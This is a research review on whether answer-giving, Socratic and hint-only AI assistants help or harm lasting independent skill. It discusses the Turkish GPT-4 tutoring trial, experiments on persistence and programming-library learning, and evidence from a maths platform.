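# Socratic and scaffolded AI assistance, and whether it builds lasting independent judgment

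## Two ways an assistant can help, and how lasting judgment is measured

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People use it for homework, code, medical worries and news stories they aren't sure they believe. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) puts coursework at roughly one in eight conversations on one major platform, where the most common pattern of use is also the simplest, with the user handing over a task and getting an output back.

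An assistant can help someone do their current task, and it can leave them better able to do the next one alone. Doing one doesn't guarantee the other. Designers who care about the second kind of help have built assistants that withhold some of the first, and many of these borrow from Socrates, who taught mostly by asking questions in Plato's dialogues.

One example shows the range. Suppose a woman receives a message in a family chat: a university study has found that a daily glass of beetroot juice lowers blood pressure better than tablets do. Suppose also that the study exists, but had thirty volunteers and compared the juice with water, never with tablets. She pastes the message into an assistant and asks whether it is true. The assistant could do any of these things:

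- rule on the claim: it is false, and she should keep taking her tablets;
- give the same ruling and explain it, pointing to the thirty volunteers and the missing comparison;
- ask her who ran the study, how many people took part and what the juice was up against, and let her reach the conclusion;
- show her the study, wait until she has recorded her own judgment, and only then give its verdict.

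An *answer-giving assistant* supplies a solution or verdict when asked, with or without an explanation. A *Socratic assistant* asks questions that lead the user to the answer. Waiting for the user's reply is a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *Scaffolding* is the broader term for temporary support, such as hints or steps, that helps learners do a task themselves. A *guarded tutor* is an AI tutor instructed to give hints rather than full solutions, like the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model that researchers tried with Turkish high school students.

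These labels describe how an assistant was designed, which may differ from how people use it. Fan therefore uses one symbol for the condition an experimenter assigns and another for the share of the thinking the person does. A bored pupil can click through hints until the answer appears, while a careful reader who is given only a verdict can still check it. A trial that compares two designs tests only the designs, so any claim about who did the thinking needs further evidence.

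### Why good practice is a poor guide to learning

How well people do while using an assistant may not show how much they have learned. Psychologists distrusted this kind of evidence long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, uses *performance* for what can be observed during practice or just after it, which goes up and down, and *learning* for the fairly permanent change that may or may not underlie it. Learning shows up as *retention*, which Pan and Bjork (2020) define as keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, and *transfer*, which they define as being able to use it in situations unlike those in training.

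Performance during study and lasting learning can move in opposite directions. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Roediger and Karpicke had people read short passages, then either reread them or try to recall them without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the people who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had revisited only the 70 percent or so of the text that they could recall. Rohrer and Taylor found the same pattern in mathematics when they taught people to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. People who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice but did worse a week later than those who practised the shapes in mixed order.

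A third line of experiments is directly relevant to the assistant that waits. Researchers showed people a word such as "whale" and asked them to guess the word paired with it (here, "mammal") before revealing it. The link was weak enough that nearly everybody guessed wrong, but people still remembered these pairs better than pairs they had simply read. So making people commit to an answer first might help them learn even when the answer is wrong.

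Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles of this sort, which make practice harder and slower but help people retain more of what they learn. In Fan's view, the recalling, checking and correcting that feel like struggle are part of how a skill forms, and an assistant that does them by default also takes away the opportunity to learn.

Learners are bad at noticing any of this. Bjork (1999) warned that their own performance during training can mislead them, and the review by Soderstrom and Bjork gives many examples. When the British postal service needed its workers to learn to type postcodes, Baddeley and Longman found that spreading the practice over more days improved long-term retention. The workers on that schedule were less satisfied with it because they felt they were falling behind the others, which at that point they were. In a later survey, 93 percent of undergraduates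 picked cramming over spaced study as the better way to learn. A user's report that a chatbot taught her a lot, or that its questions were a waste of time, is therefore weak evidence of how much she learned.

These experiments used word pairs, keystrokes, prose passages and geometry, but judging whether a health claim is sound takes background knowledge and some sense of whom to trust. Whether desirable difficulties work the same way for such judgments needs to be tested.

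### The assistance dilemma

Not every difficulty is desirable, and withholding help does not always teach more. Koedinger and Aleven worked on Cognitive Tutors, teaching programs that follow a pupil through a problem, give feedback on each step and offer hints on request. Designers of such programs must decide how much information to give and how much to hold back, which Koedinger and Aleven called the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help leaves the pupil with nothing to do, while too little leaves the pupil to flounder, waste time and perhaps give up.

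Teachers have disagreed for generations about how much help to give students. Some favour direct instruction and drill, while others favour discovery and pupils' initiative. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out Koedinger and Aleven's view that choosing one side will not resolve the disagreement, because the right amount of help depends on the instructional goal and on what the student already knows in relation to that goal. Researchers have to work out the right amount along each dimension of help.

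The beetroot message shows why both conditions matter. A nurse who is asked what the study compared the juice with will probably see the flaw at once. Someone who has never heard of a control group won't know how to answer, and would learn more from a short explanation. People's goals also differ. A woman deciding whether to skip tonight's tablet needs to be told to take it; she can learn about study design later. Trattner (2026) makes a related point in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a working paper on how to evaluate claim-checking assistants: much of the value of AI lies in sparing people unnecessary work, so extra effort is justified only if the person practises something that will be useful later.

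### Boosts and nudges

Behavioural scientists distinguish between *nudges*, which steer people's choices, and *boosts*, which strengthen their ability to choose. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without removing any options or much changing the financial incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan, which works because most people never opt out. A boost, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define it, aims to improve people's competence and leaves them to decide how to act. Its purpose has to be open because people must cooperate to learn a skill, and they are free to decline it.

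Herzog and Hertwig (2025) illustrate the idea with a medical example in *Boosting*. At a clinic, 10 percent of walk-in patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of those who have it, 80 percent show a particular set of symptoms, and of those who do not, 10 percent show the same symptoms. The problem is to find the chance that a patient with these symptoms has sepsis. Many people can't solve it when it is stated in percentages, but it becomes nearly easy when they imagine a hundred patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those show the symptoms. Ninety do not have it, and nine of those show the symptoms. So eight of the seventeen patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47 percent.

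If the clinic prints its figures in this friendlier form, it gives its doctors a *short-term boost*, which helps them reason about those figures only as long as someone else prepares them. If it teaches them to convert the figures themselves, it gives them a *long-term boost*, which they can use on any figures they meet. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught the conversion with a computer tutorial, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that they found no drop in performance after 15 weeks. For suspicious news, the equivalent is training in *lateral reading*, a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave a doubtful page and search for what others say about its source.

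Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose distinguishing a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. If behaviour goes back to where it was, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. They acknowledge that a nudge repeated often enough can build a habit and so become a boost by accident, and that educational nudges, such as warnings and reminders, largely overlap with short-term boosts. They treat whether boosts work better as an empirical question. Herzog and Hertwig add that a boost is unlikely to work unless people have both the ability and the motivation to build the skill, a condition that may be hard to meet for an assistant whose users mostly came for an answer.

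### Four questions to ask of any test

The take-it-away criterion applies almost unchanged to AI assistants. Researchers switch the assistant off and see what people can still do without it. Four details of the test matter most for what the result can mean.

| Question | Easier test | Harder test | What the easier test can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant available? | Assisted | Unaided | The correct answers may be the assistant's |
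| Which items does the test use? | Ones from practice | New ones | People may only remember those answers |
| When does it take place? | Immediately | Days or weeks later | The effect may soon fade |
| What must people do? | The trained task | Withstand real persuasion | The skill may not survive an opponent |

Trattner combines the first three requirements in a single definition. He defines *epistemic transfer* as the effect of earlier work with an AI claim-checker on how well people later judge new claims without it. He adds that "without it" needs to be specified. Testing people who can still use a search engine measures a different ability from testing people who have only their memory, even though neither group has the AI.

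New items vary in how closely they resemble the ones used in practice. *Near transfer* means using a learned skill on similar tasks, as when the woman with the beetroot message sees a claim about garlic and cholesterol and thinks to ask what the garlic was compared with. *Far transfer* means using it on tasks that differ in content or setting, as when she asks the same question about a politician's boast about crime figures. Withstanding persuasion is a further step still, because a salesman, a swindler or a chatbot instructed to persuade, unlike a headline in an experiment, can answer her objections and try another approach.

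Every result also needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change its sign. Trattner's main quantity is a simple difference:

*transfer effect = average later score after using the assistant − average later score after the comparison activity*

In a hypothetical study, people who practised with an assistant that gives verdicts judge 65 percent of new claims correctly on their own a month later. People who spent the same time on something unrelated manage 60 percent, and people who spent it checking claims without AI manage 72 percent. The assistant's effect is then +5 points compared with the unrelated activity and −7 points compared with practice without AI. The −7 doesn't mean that anyone lost skill, because the assistant's users may have started at 58 percent and improved by less than they could have. To show a loss, researchers would also need to test people before the practice.

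Trattner separates this from what he calls the *tool-removal cost*, the gap between people's scores with and without the assistant at the same point in time. If the same people score 85 percent with the assistant and 65 percent without it, the gap is 20 points. This measures how much the tool contributes now, but does not show that using it has made them worse at working without it.

### Sizes of effects, and doubt that is not discernment

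Studies use different tests, so researchers often express results in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the tutored group averages 3 points higher, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. With the usual bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 58 percent of it. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same student above 69 percent, and 1 SD above 84 percent. But the effect size depends on the spread as well as the gain, so the same 3 points would be 0.5 SD in a class with a standard deviation of 6 points. Two effects of the same size in SD may therefore represent quite different gains, particularly if one comes from a quiz on material just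 taught and the other from a broad exam months later.

Tests of judgment have a trap of their own. *Discernment* is the ability to tell true from false, and it is easy to confuse with doubting everything more. Suppose people read ten true and ten false headlines and say which they believe. All the numbers here are invented:

| Group | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Difference | Correct out of 20 |
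|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| More suspicious | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| More trusting | 9 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| More discerning | 7 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

If an experimenter showed only the false headlines, belief would fall from five to two in both the suspicious group and the discerning group, and the two would appear equally successful. Including true headlines shows that the suspicious group has not become any better at telling true from false. It has only raised its threshold for believing a headline, so for each false headline it now rejects, it also rejects a true one it used to accept.

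The trade-off may be worse outside the laboratory, where usually less than half of what people read is false. If 90 of 100 headlines were true and each group's accuracy rates stayed the same, the untrained group would judge 68 correctly, the discerning group would judge 71 correctly, and the suspicious group would drop to 44. Teaching people to doubt can therefore produce excellent results on a test with many false headlines but leave them worse informed by their everyday reading.

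The test for each kind of assistant is whether its users can still tell sound claims from unsound ones some weeks later, working alone and on claims nobody has coached them on. A further test is whether they can still do so when someone is actively trying to change their minds.

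## The Turkish high school trial of unrestricted and guarded GPT-4

In the autumn of 2023, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania let high school students in Turkey practise mathematics with GPT-4, then gave them an exam without it. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's online magazine, that the idea came partly from teachers who were struggling with students copying homework answers.

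*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported that students with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 did better in practice than a control group who used only books and notes, but worse in the exam. Students whose version gave hints did far better than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam. The team's 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the prompts, the exam questions and the detailed analysis.

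The trial is fairly good evidence that unrestricted GPT-4 set these students back, but much weaker evidence that the guarded tutor avoided this harm because it withheld answers.

### About fifty classes, four sessions

The school had about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven. It places students in classes at random, except for honours classes. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the whole trial, using a program that balanced the groups and worked around a limited supply of laptops. Assigning whole classes kept students from sharing a chatbot with classmates who weren't supposed to have it. It also made the margins of error wider, because the trial compared about fifty classes rather than a thousand separate students.

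Every class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics curriculum in each grade. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems. The control group used textbooks and notes but no devices, while the other two groups also had laptops running one of the two versions of GPT-4. Finally, everyone sat an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice answers right even if they learned nothing from them. Independent graders marked the papers without knowing each student's group.

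The teachers who wrote the questions paired each exam problem with a similar practice problem. In one tenth-grade session, the practice problem asked how many ways 12 people can form three teams of four. The exam problem asked how many ways 15 people can form three teams of five, called A, B and C. Students have to divide by six in the practice problem because swapping whole teams makes no difference, but they must not do so in the exam problem because the teams are named. A student who understood the practice solution could adapt it, while one who had only copied it would probably divide by six again.

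In the previous section's terms, this is a test of near transfer. Students took it immediately after practice, so the trial cannot show what they remembered weeks later.

Reported sizes for the trial differ because they cover different groups of students. The researchers give "nearly 1,000" as a round figure for everyone in the classes. Of these, 943 completed a background survey. The main results exclude the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, leaving 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with unrestricted GPT-4 and 277 with the guarded tutor. Most of them sat several of the exams, so the main analysis uses 2,848 sets of scores.

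### What the prompts contained

Both versions used the same model and the same chat window. They differed only in the prompt, which students could not see.

The unrestricted version, which the researchers called GPT Base, had a prompt of a few sentences. It instructed GPT-4 to tutor a student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully, and then gave the text of the problem. GPT Base was therefore set up as a tutor, but students could decide what sort of help they got.

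The guarded version, GPT Tutor, had a much longer prompt. It instructed GPT-4 to ask students for their work so far and where they were stuck before giving any help. GPT-4 should then reveal as little as possible and add more only if the student still struggled. A hint could include the next step but never the full solution, even if the student tried to get GPT-4 to ignore its instructions. GPT-4 also had to tell students whether their answers were right, and ask them to explain any right answer they reached without help.

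Teachers at the school supplied the rest of the prompt separately for each problem, including one or more correct solutions, the mistakes students commonly make and advice on how to respond to them. Take an eleventh-grade problem, to find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and broke the solution into four steps:

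1. find the slope of the original line, which is 2/3;
2. recall that parallel lines have equal slopes;
3. write the new line as y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2);
4. simplify.

If the student had made no progress, GPT-4 was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they said the slope was 2 because that was the number in front of x, GPT-4 was to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

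None of this required new software beyond the chat window. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, quotes Alp Sungu, another of the researchers, calling it "fairly simple prompt engineering". The team's published sample prompt for the line problem mistakenly describes the lesson as one on conditional propositions, a topic in logic.

### What the percentages mean in marks

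The headline results are percentages of the control group's average, which was low. The table converts them into marks out of 100. The figures for the two GPT-4 groups are the control average plus the researchers' estimated effect.

| Group | Practice, assisted | Exam, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 42.1 (+48%, +0.48 SD) | 26.7 (−17%, −0.19 SD) |
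| Guarded tutor | 64.5 (+127%, +1.26 SD) | 31.7 (−1%, −0.01 SD) |

The 17 percent drop on the exam for students with unrestricted GPT-4 was therefore a loss of about 5 marks. If the exam had been easier and the control group had averaged 80, the same loss would have been a drop of less than 7 percent. The 127 percent gain in practice was a large one, at 36 marks, but it came while students could use the tutor. There was no sign of it on the exam, where the estimated difference from the control group was less than half a mark.

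The size of the harm is also uncertain. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a report with the same title as the working paper, Donohue and Christensen (2024) reran the main analysis on data that the trial's researchers had shared and got the same estimates. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the loss with unrestricted GPT-4 runs from 1 mark to nearly 10, or about 3 to 31 percent of the control average.

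The size of the loss also depends on the choice of analysis. The 17 percent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for students' previous grades, their teacher, the grader, the session and the year group. Before the trial, Bastani and colleagues had registered a simpler plan to compare the groups' average scores. That comparison gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11 percent. Versions of the regression that add the honours classes, more background information or students who skipped the survey give losses of 4 to 7 marks. Five class sessions went ahead without the planned GPT-4 help, for instance because laptops arrived late or a teacher did not realise the class was due to use them, but leaving these sessions out barely changes the results.

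So the size of the harm is uncertain, but every analysis finds a loss that is unlikely to be due to chance. There is little sign that the loss fell mainly on one kind of student. Unrestricted GPT-4 helped weaker students more during practice, which narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest, but the gap was no narrower in the exam. Donohue and Christensen found no difference in harm between students who had used ChatGPT before and those who had not. However, some students answered the survey question about prior use after the sessions had begun, so it is a poor measure of what they had used beforehand.

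### What students typed, and what they thought they had learned

The researchers recorded every conversation and grouped the students' opening messages by type. With the unrestricted version, the most common message was "What is the answer?" In the first session, 38 percent of opening messages contained the pasted text of the problem, another 29 percent were requests for the answer, and only 8 percent were requests for help in solving it. By the fourth session, requests for the answer had risen to 36 percent.

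Students with the guarded tutor sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer in each session than students with the unrestricted version, who averaged 15.5 minutes. The share of their opening messages that pasted in the question fell from 31 percent in the first session to 13 percent in the fourth. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students learned to engage with the tutor over time.

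That may be too generous, because the researchers counted any request for help as engagement. In the fourth session, 22 percent of opening messages were versions of one stock sentence asking the tutor to help work out how to solve the problem, which a student can send without having thought about the problem. The share of opening messages that proposed an answer, which is better evidence of effort, was 27 percent in the first session and 24 percent in the fourth. The logs show that far fewer students could get by on asking for answers, but they can't show how hard students were thinking between messages.

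Students were poor judges of the effect on their own learning. After each exam, those who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group, although they had done worse. Those who had used the guarded tutor rated the practice session as more useful and thought they had done better in the exam, but they hadn't. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have GPT-4's help. Compared with the control group, students with the unrestricted version offered about two minutes more and those with the guarded tutor nearly four. Their willingness to give up time may be partly sensible, since GPT-4 would have helped them during the exam.

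### Copying or wrong answers

The researchers asked the unrestricted version of GPT-4 for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. It used a faulty method in 42 percent of its replies, and a sound method with wrong arithmetic in 8 percent. Students might therefore have done badly in the exam because GPT-4 taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers and learned no method.

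Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch", and offer two pieces of evidence besides the chat logs. First, if wrong methods were to blame, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. GPT-4's faulty methods did lower their practice marks, but the researchers found no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Second, GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its faulty methods did, even though high school students know arithmetic well enough to catch a slip if they are following the working. This suggests that many of them were not following it.

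Copying probably explains much of the harm, but the analysis doesn't rule out that GPT-4's errors contributed. For problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the same regression gives an estimated exam loss of 3.5 marks, with a margin of error of about 5 marks either way. At GPT-4's actual error rates, the estimated loss is about 5.5 marks, so roughly 2 marks are associated with errors. Both parts of this estimate are imprecise, so the trial leaves open how much harm an unrestricted assistant would have done if its answers had been reliable.

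This matters for the guarded tutor because its prompt changed two things at once. It held back full solutions, and it gave GPT-4 the correct solution to work from. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as tutors in engineering mechanics, makes the same distinction, describing the guardrails in this trial as a combination of teaching method and technical correctness. Separating the two would take four groups, and the trial had only two of them:

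| | GPT-4 works out the solution itself | Teachers supply the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers on request** | Unrestricted version | No group |
| **Hints only** | No group | Guarded tutor |

Students given teacher-checked answers on request might have copied them just as readily and done just as badly in the exam, which would support the view that withholding answers is what protects learning. But they might also have learned something from reading sound worked solutions. Hints without a checked solution could also have failed, because a tutor without the right answer may tell a student whose work is correct to look for a mistake. Along with giving hints, the guarded tutor asked students to show their work, corrected specific mistakes and confirmed right answers. The trial supports this combination over the unrestricted version, but doesn't show which parts of it were necessary.

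### No gain from the guarded tutor

The guarded tutor produced a large gain during practice and avoided the harm, but it did not teach students more than a textbook and their own notes did. In Donohue and Christensen's re-analysis, the 95 percent interval for the tutor's effect on the exam runs from about 3 marks below the control group to about 2 marks above, a gain of only 0.08 SD.

Donohue and Christensen warn that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect here. They calculate that it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 marks or more. But their formula doesn't account for students' previous grades, which help predict exam scores. The actual analysis does, which is why its interval is much narrower than their calculation suggests. A small benefit is still possible, but a substantial one on this exam looks unlikely.

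The conditions were also favourable. The same small team of teachers wrote the practice problems, the exam problems and the notes on common mistakes, so the tutor's help closely matched what the exam would test.

The control group earned only 28 percent of the available marks in practice and the guarded group earned 65 percent, yet the two groups did equally well when tested alone. One possible reason is that the guarded tutor still did much of the work for students by revealing the next step and confirming correct answers, so a persistent student could finish a problem without being able to choose the steps alone. Another is that the control group learned from its unsuccessful attempts, as the experiments on desirable difficulties would suggest. The trial did not test either explanation.

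The trial also had no group that sat the exam without practising first, so the 17 percent figure does not show that students with unrestricted GPT-4 lost skills they already had.

The trial took place in one school and one subject, when chatbots were new to many students. It also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, which got nearly half the practice problems wrong. A more accurate model would mislead students less often but give them less reason to check its work, so the exam loss could shrink or grow. Later trials of other tools have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite Shen and Tamkin's finding that software developers who learned a programming library with AI did worse on an unaided test. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, undergraduates with open access to AI did better, even a week later.

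## Experiments on persistence and skill after AI help ends

In the Turkish trial, GPT-4 got nearly half the practice problems wrong, so its mistakes may have caused some of the harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with a more reliable assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the maths experiments, the assistant's prompt contained the correct solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. In sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, people who practised with the assistant then did worse on their own than a control group that had practised without it.

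The researchers ran three experiments with American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to ones like ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. About half of them had the assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. One of those three had already appeared in the practice set and the others resembled it, so the experiment tested near transfer at most. People could skip any problem, and they earned the same fee whatever they answered.

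Liu and colleagues then repeated the fraction experiment with a better design and ran a third experiment on reading. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose which of four answers best described how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group / control | Skipped, AI group / control |
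|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% (−0.45 SD) | 20% / 11% (+0.27 SD) |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% (−0.20 SD) | 10% / 7% (+0.10 SD, could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% (−0.42 SD) | 8% / 1% (+0.42 SD) |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group could use the assistant's answers to reach three. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people with an unaided pretest and lost about 12 percent of each group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

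The two groups also received different instructions in the repeat and the reading experiment, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The control group's instructions urged people to take their time and, for fractions, to use pen and paper, while the AI group's instructions encouraged them to use the AI.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a clear sign of low persistence because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people who can't divide fractions have little reason to try, and anyone paid a flat fee can finish sooner by skipping. So the skip rate probably reflects both motivation and ability.

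### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could write both programs in full. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

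Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported the research through its fellowship programme, reports average quiz scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 52 people the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both programs and four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

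Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group away from AI. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the control group used AI anyway, and a stricter warning in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25 percent. They moved to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues had weaker safeguards. They asked people not to use outside tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use.

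The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may also complete more tasks. He imagines programmers who learn 75 percent as much from each task, which happens to be the ratio of the two quiz averages. They would break even if they did a third more tasks in the same time. The four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz, so they would have needed to work about 1.7 times as fast as the control group. They took 19.5 minutes against about 23, which is 1.2 times as fast, so the extra speed in this experiment was far too small to make up the difference. This calculation crudely treats a quiz score as an amount of learning that adds up from task to task, and a newer assistant might be much faster than GPT-4o.

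In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how tempting the help was. They gave 124 people logic puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, practised for 20, then worked alone again. During practice, two of the three groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

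The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 in the group without the button, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. This order fits the idea that help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. In the final stage all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the group without help.

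Whether this counts as *deskilling* depends on the definition. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing people's unaided decisions after repeated help with the decisions they would have made had they never had help. By that standard, people who improve more slowly than they would have without help count as deskilled, even though they are better than when they started. Other experiments have found no loss of either kind. Trattner cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who saw a benefit while help was available but detected neither harm nor learning afterwards.

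### What people did with the help

At the end of the repeated fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Control group) | – | 77% | 7% |

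These results seem to favor hints, and Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a Socratic assistant might avoid reducing persistence. They also warn that the comparisons may not be causal, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or more conscientious, than those who asked for answers, in which case they would have done better on the test whatever the assistant did.

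The people who ignored the assistant show how large this problem could be. They practised without AI, much as the control group did, yet their solve rate on the test was 12 percentage points higher. The assistant is unlikely to have caused that gap because they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The four groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, which can't measure ability well, let alone motivation. If prior differences can produce a gap this large, they could also explain much of the 12-point gap in the other direction, between the answer-seekers and the control group.

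The randomised part of the experiment does allow a rougher estimate, if we assume that having an unused assistant on the screen makes no difference to scores. About 12 percent of the control group would then also have ignored an assistant if given one, and would have scored about 89 percent, which leaves an average of about 75 percent for the rest of the control group. People who used the assistant averaged 68 percent, so on this assumption using it lowered their scores by about 7 points. The experiment can't be used to work out how that loss divides between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to one kind of assistant or the other, as in the Turkish trial.

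The screen recordings in the Trio experiment give a closer view of the same choices, with even smaller groups. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

- seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves (quiz average 65 percent);
- three asked for code together with an explanation of it (68 percent);
- two had the assistant write the code first, then asked questions until they understood it (86 percent);
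- four had it write everything (39 percent);
- four began with questions but ended up handing over all the coding (35 percent);
- four kept asking it to check or repair their code (24 percent).

The two people who saw complete solutions before they understood them still scored well, which doesn't fit a simple rule that seeing the answer prevents learning. But an average of two people is weak evidence, and they may simply have been good programmers. The people who kept asking the AI for fixes took the longest, at 31 minutes, and learned the least, so keeping busy wasn't enough to learn.

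Wu and colleagues similarly found that the number of times people asked for help with puzzles had no detectable relation to how much they improved, but that the share of time they spent on a puzzle before first asking did predict improvement. In their model, each extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute practice was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers afterwards. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. People also chose how long to wait, and the model adjusts for their initial skill but not for how much they enjoyed the puzzles.

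### Study time on a maths platform

These experiments lasted about an hour at most. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, a platform American students use to learn mathematics. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer in seconds by copying the result back, with graph problems. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

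Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. The data cover 3.2 million interactions. In separate tests used to place new college students in mathematics courses, time on word problems also fell when students were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

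That is good evidence that many students were using AI to get through word problems, though the researchers did not observe them doing so. The evidence that they also learned less is weaker, and comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. Over the same period, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2 to 44 percent. If students had previously answered 60 percent of word problems correctly, a fall of that size would reduce their score to about 53 percent.

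In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent instead, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use would move the results in opposite directions. But the two changes could have separate causes. Scores may have risen because students used AI during unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, made them worse at word problems. The supervised answers go back only to the third quarter of 2020, so all those from before ChatGPT date from the pandemic years. The researchers also could not follow individual students from practice to test, because the study times and the test answers come from different groups. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

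### Why performance might fall

In psychology, *cognitive offloading* means relying on an outside aid to reduce mental work. Someone using a calculator offloads the multiplication but still has to decide what to multiply. Rismanchian and colleagues use a stronger term from Shaw and Nave, *cognitive surrender*, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny.

Offloading explains why people do well while they have the assistant, but it doesn't by itself explain why they do badly afterwards. There are at least three possible reasons. They may have missed the practice that builds the skill, become less willing to struggle, or misjudged what they can do.

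Lost practice is the explanation that best fits the Trio results. The typical programmer in the control group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding ideas specific to Trio. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same on the quiz, so time spent seems to matter less than the thinking people did. However, Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to encounter more or fewer errors, and they did not measure whether people gave up.

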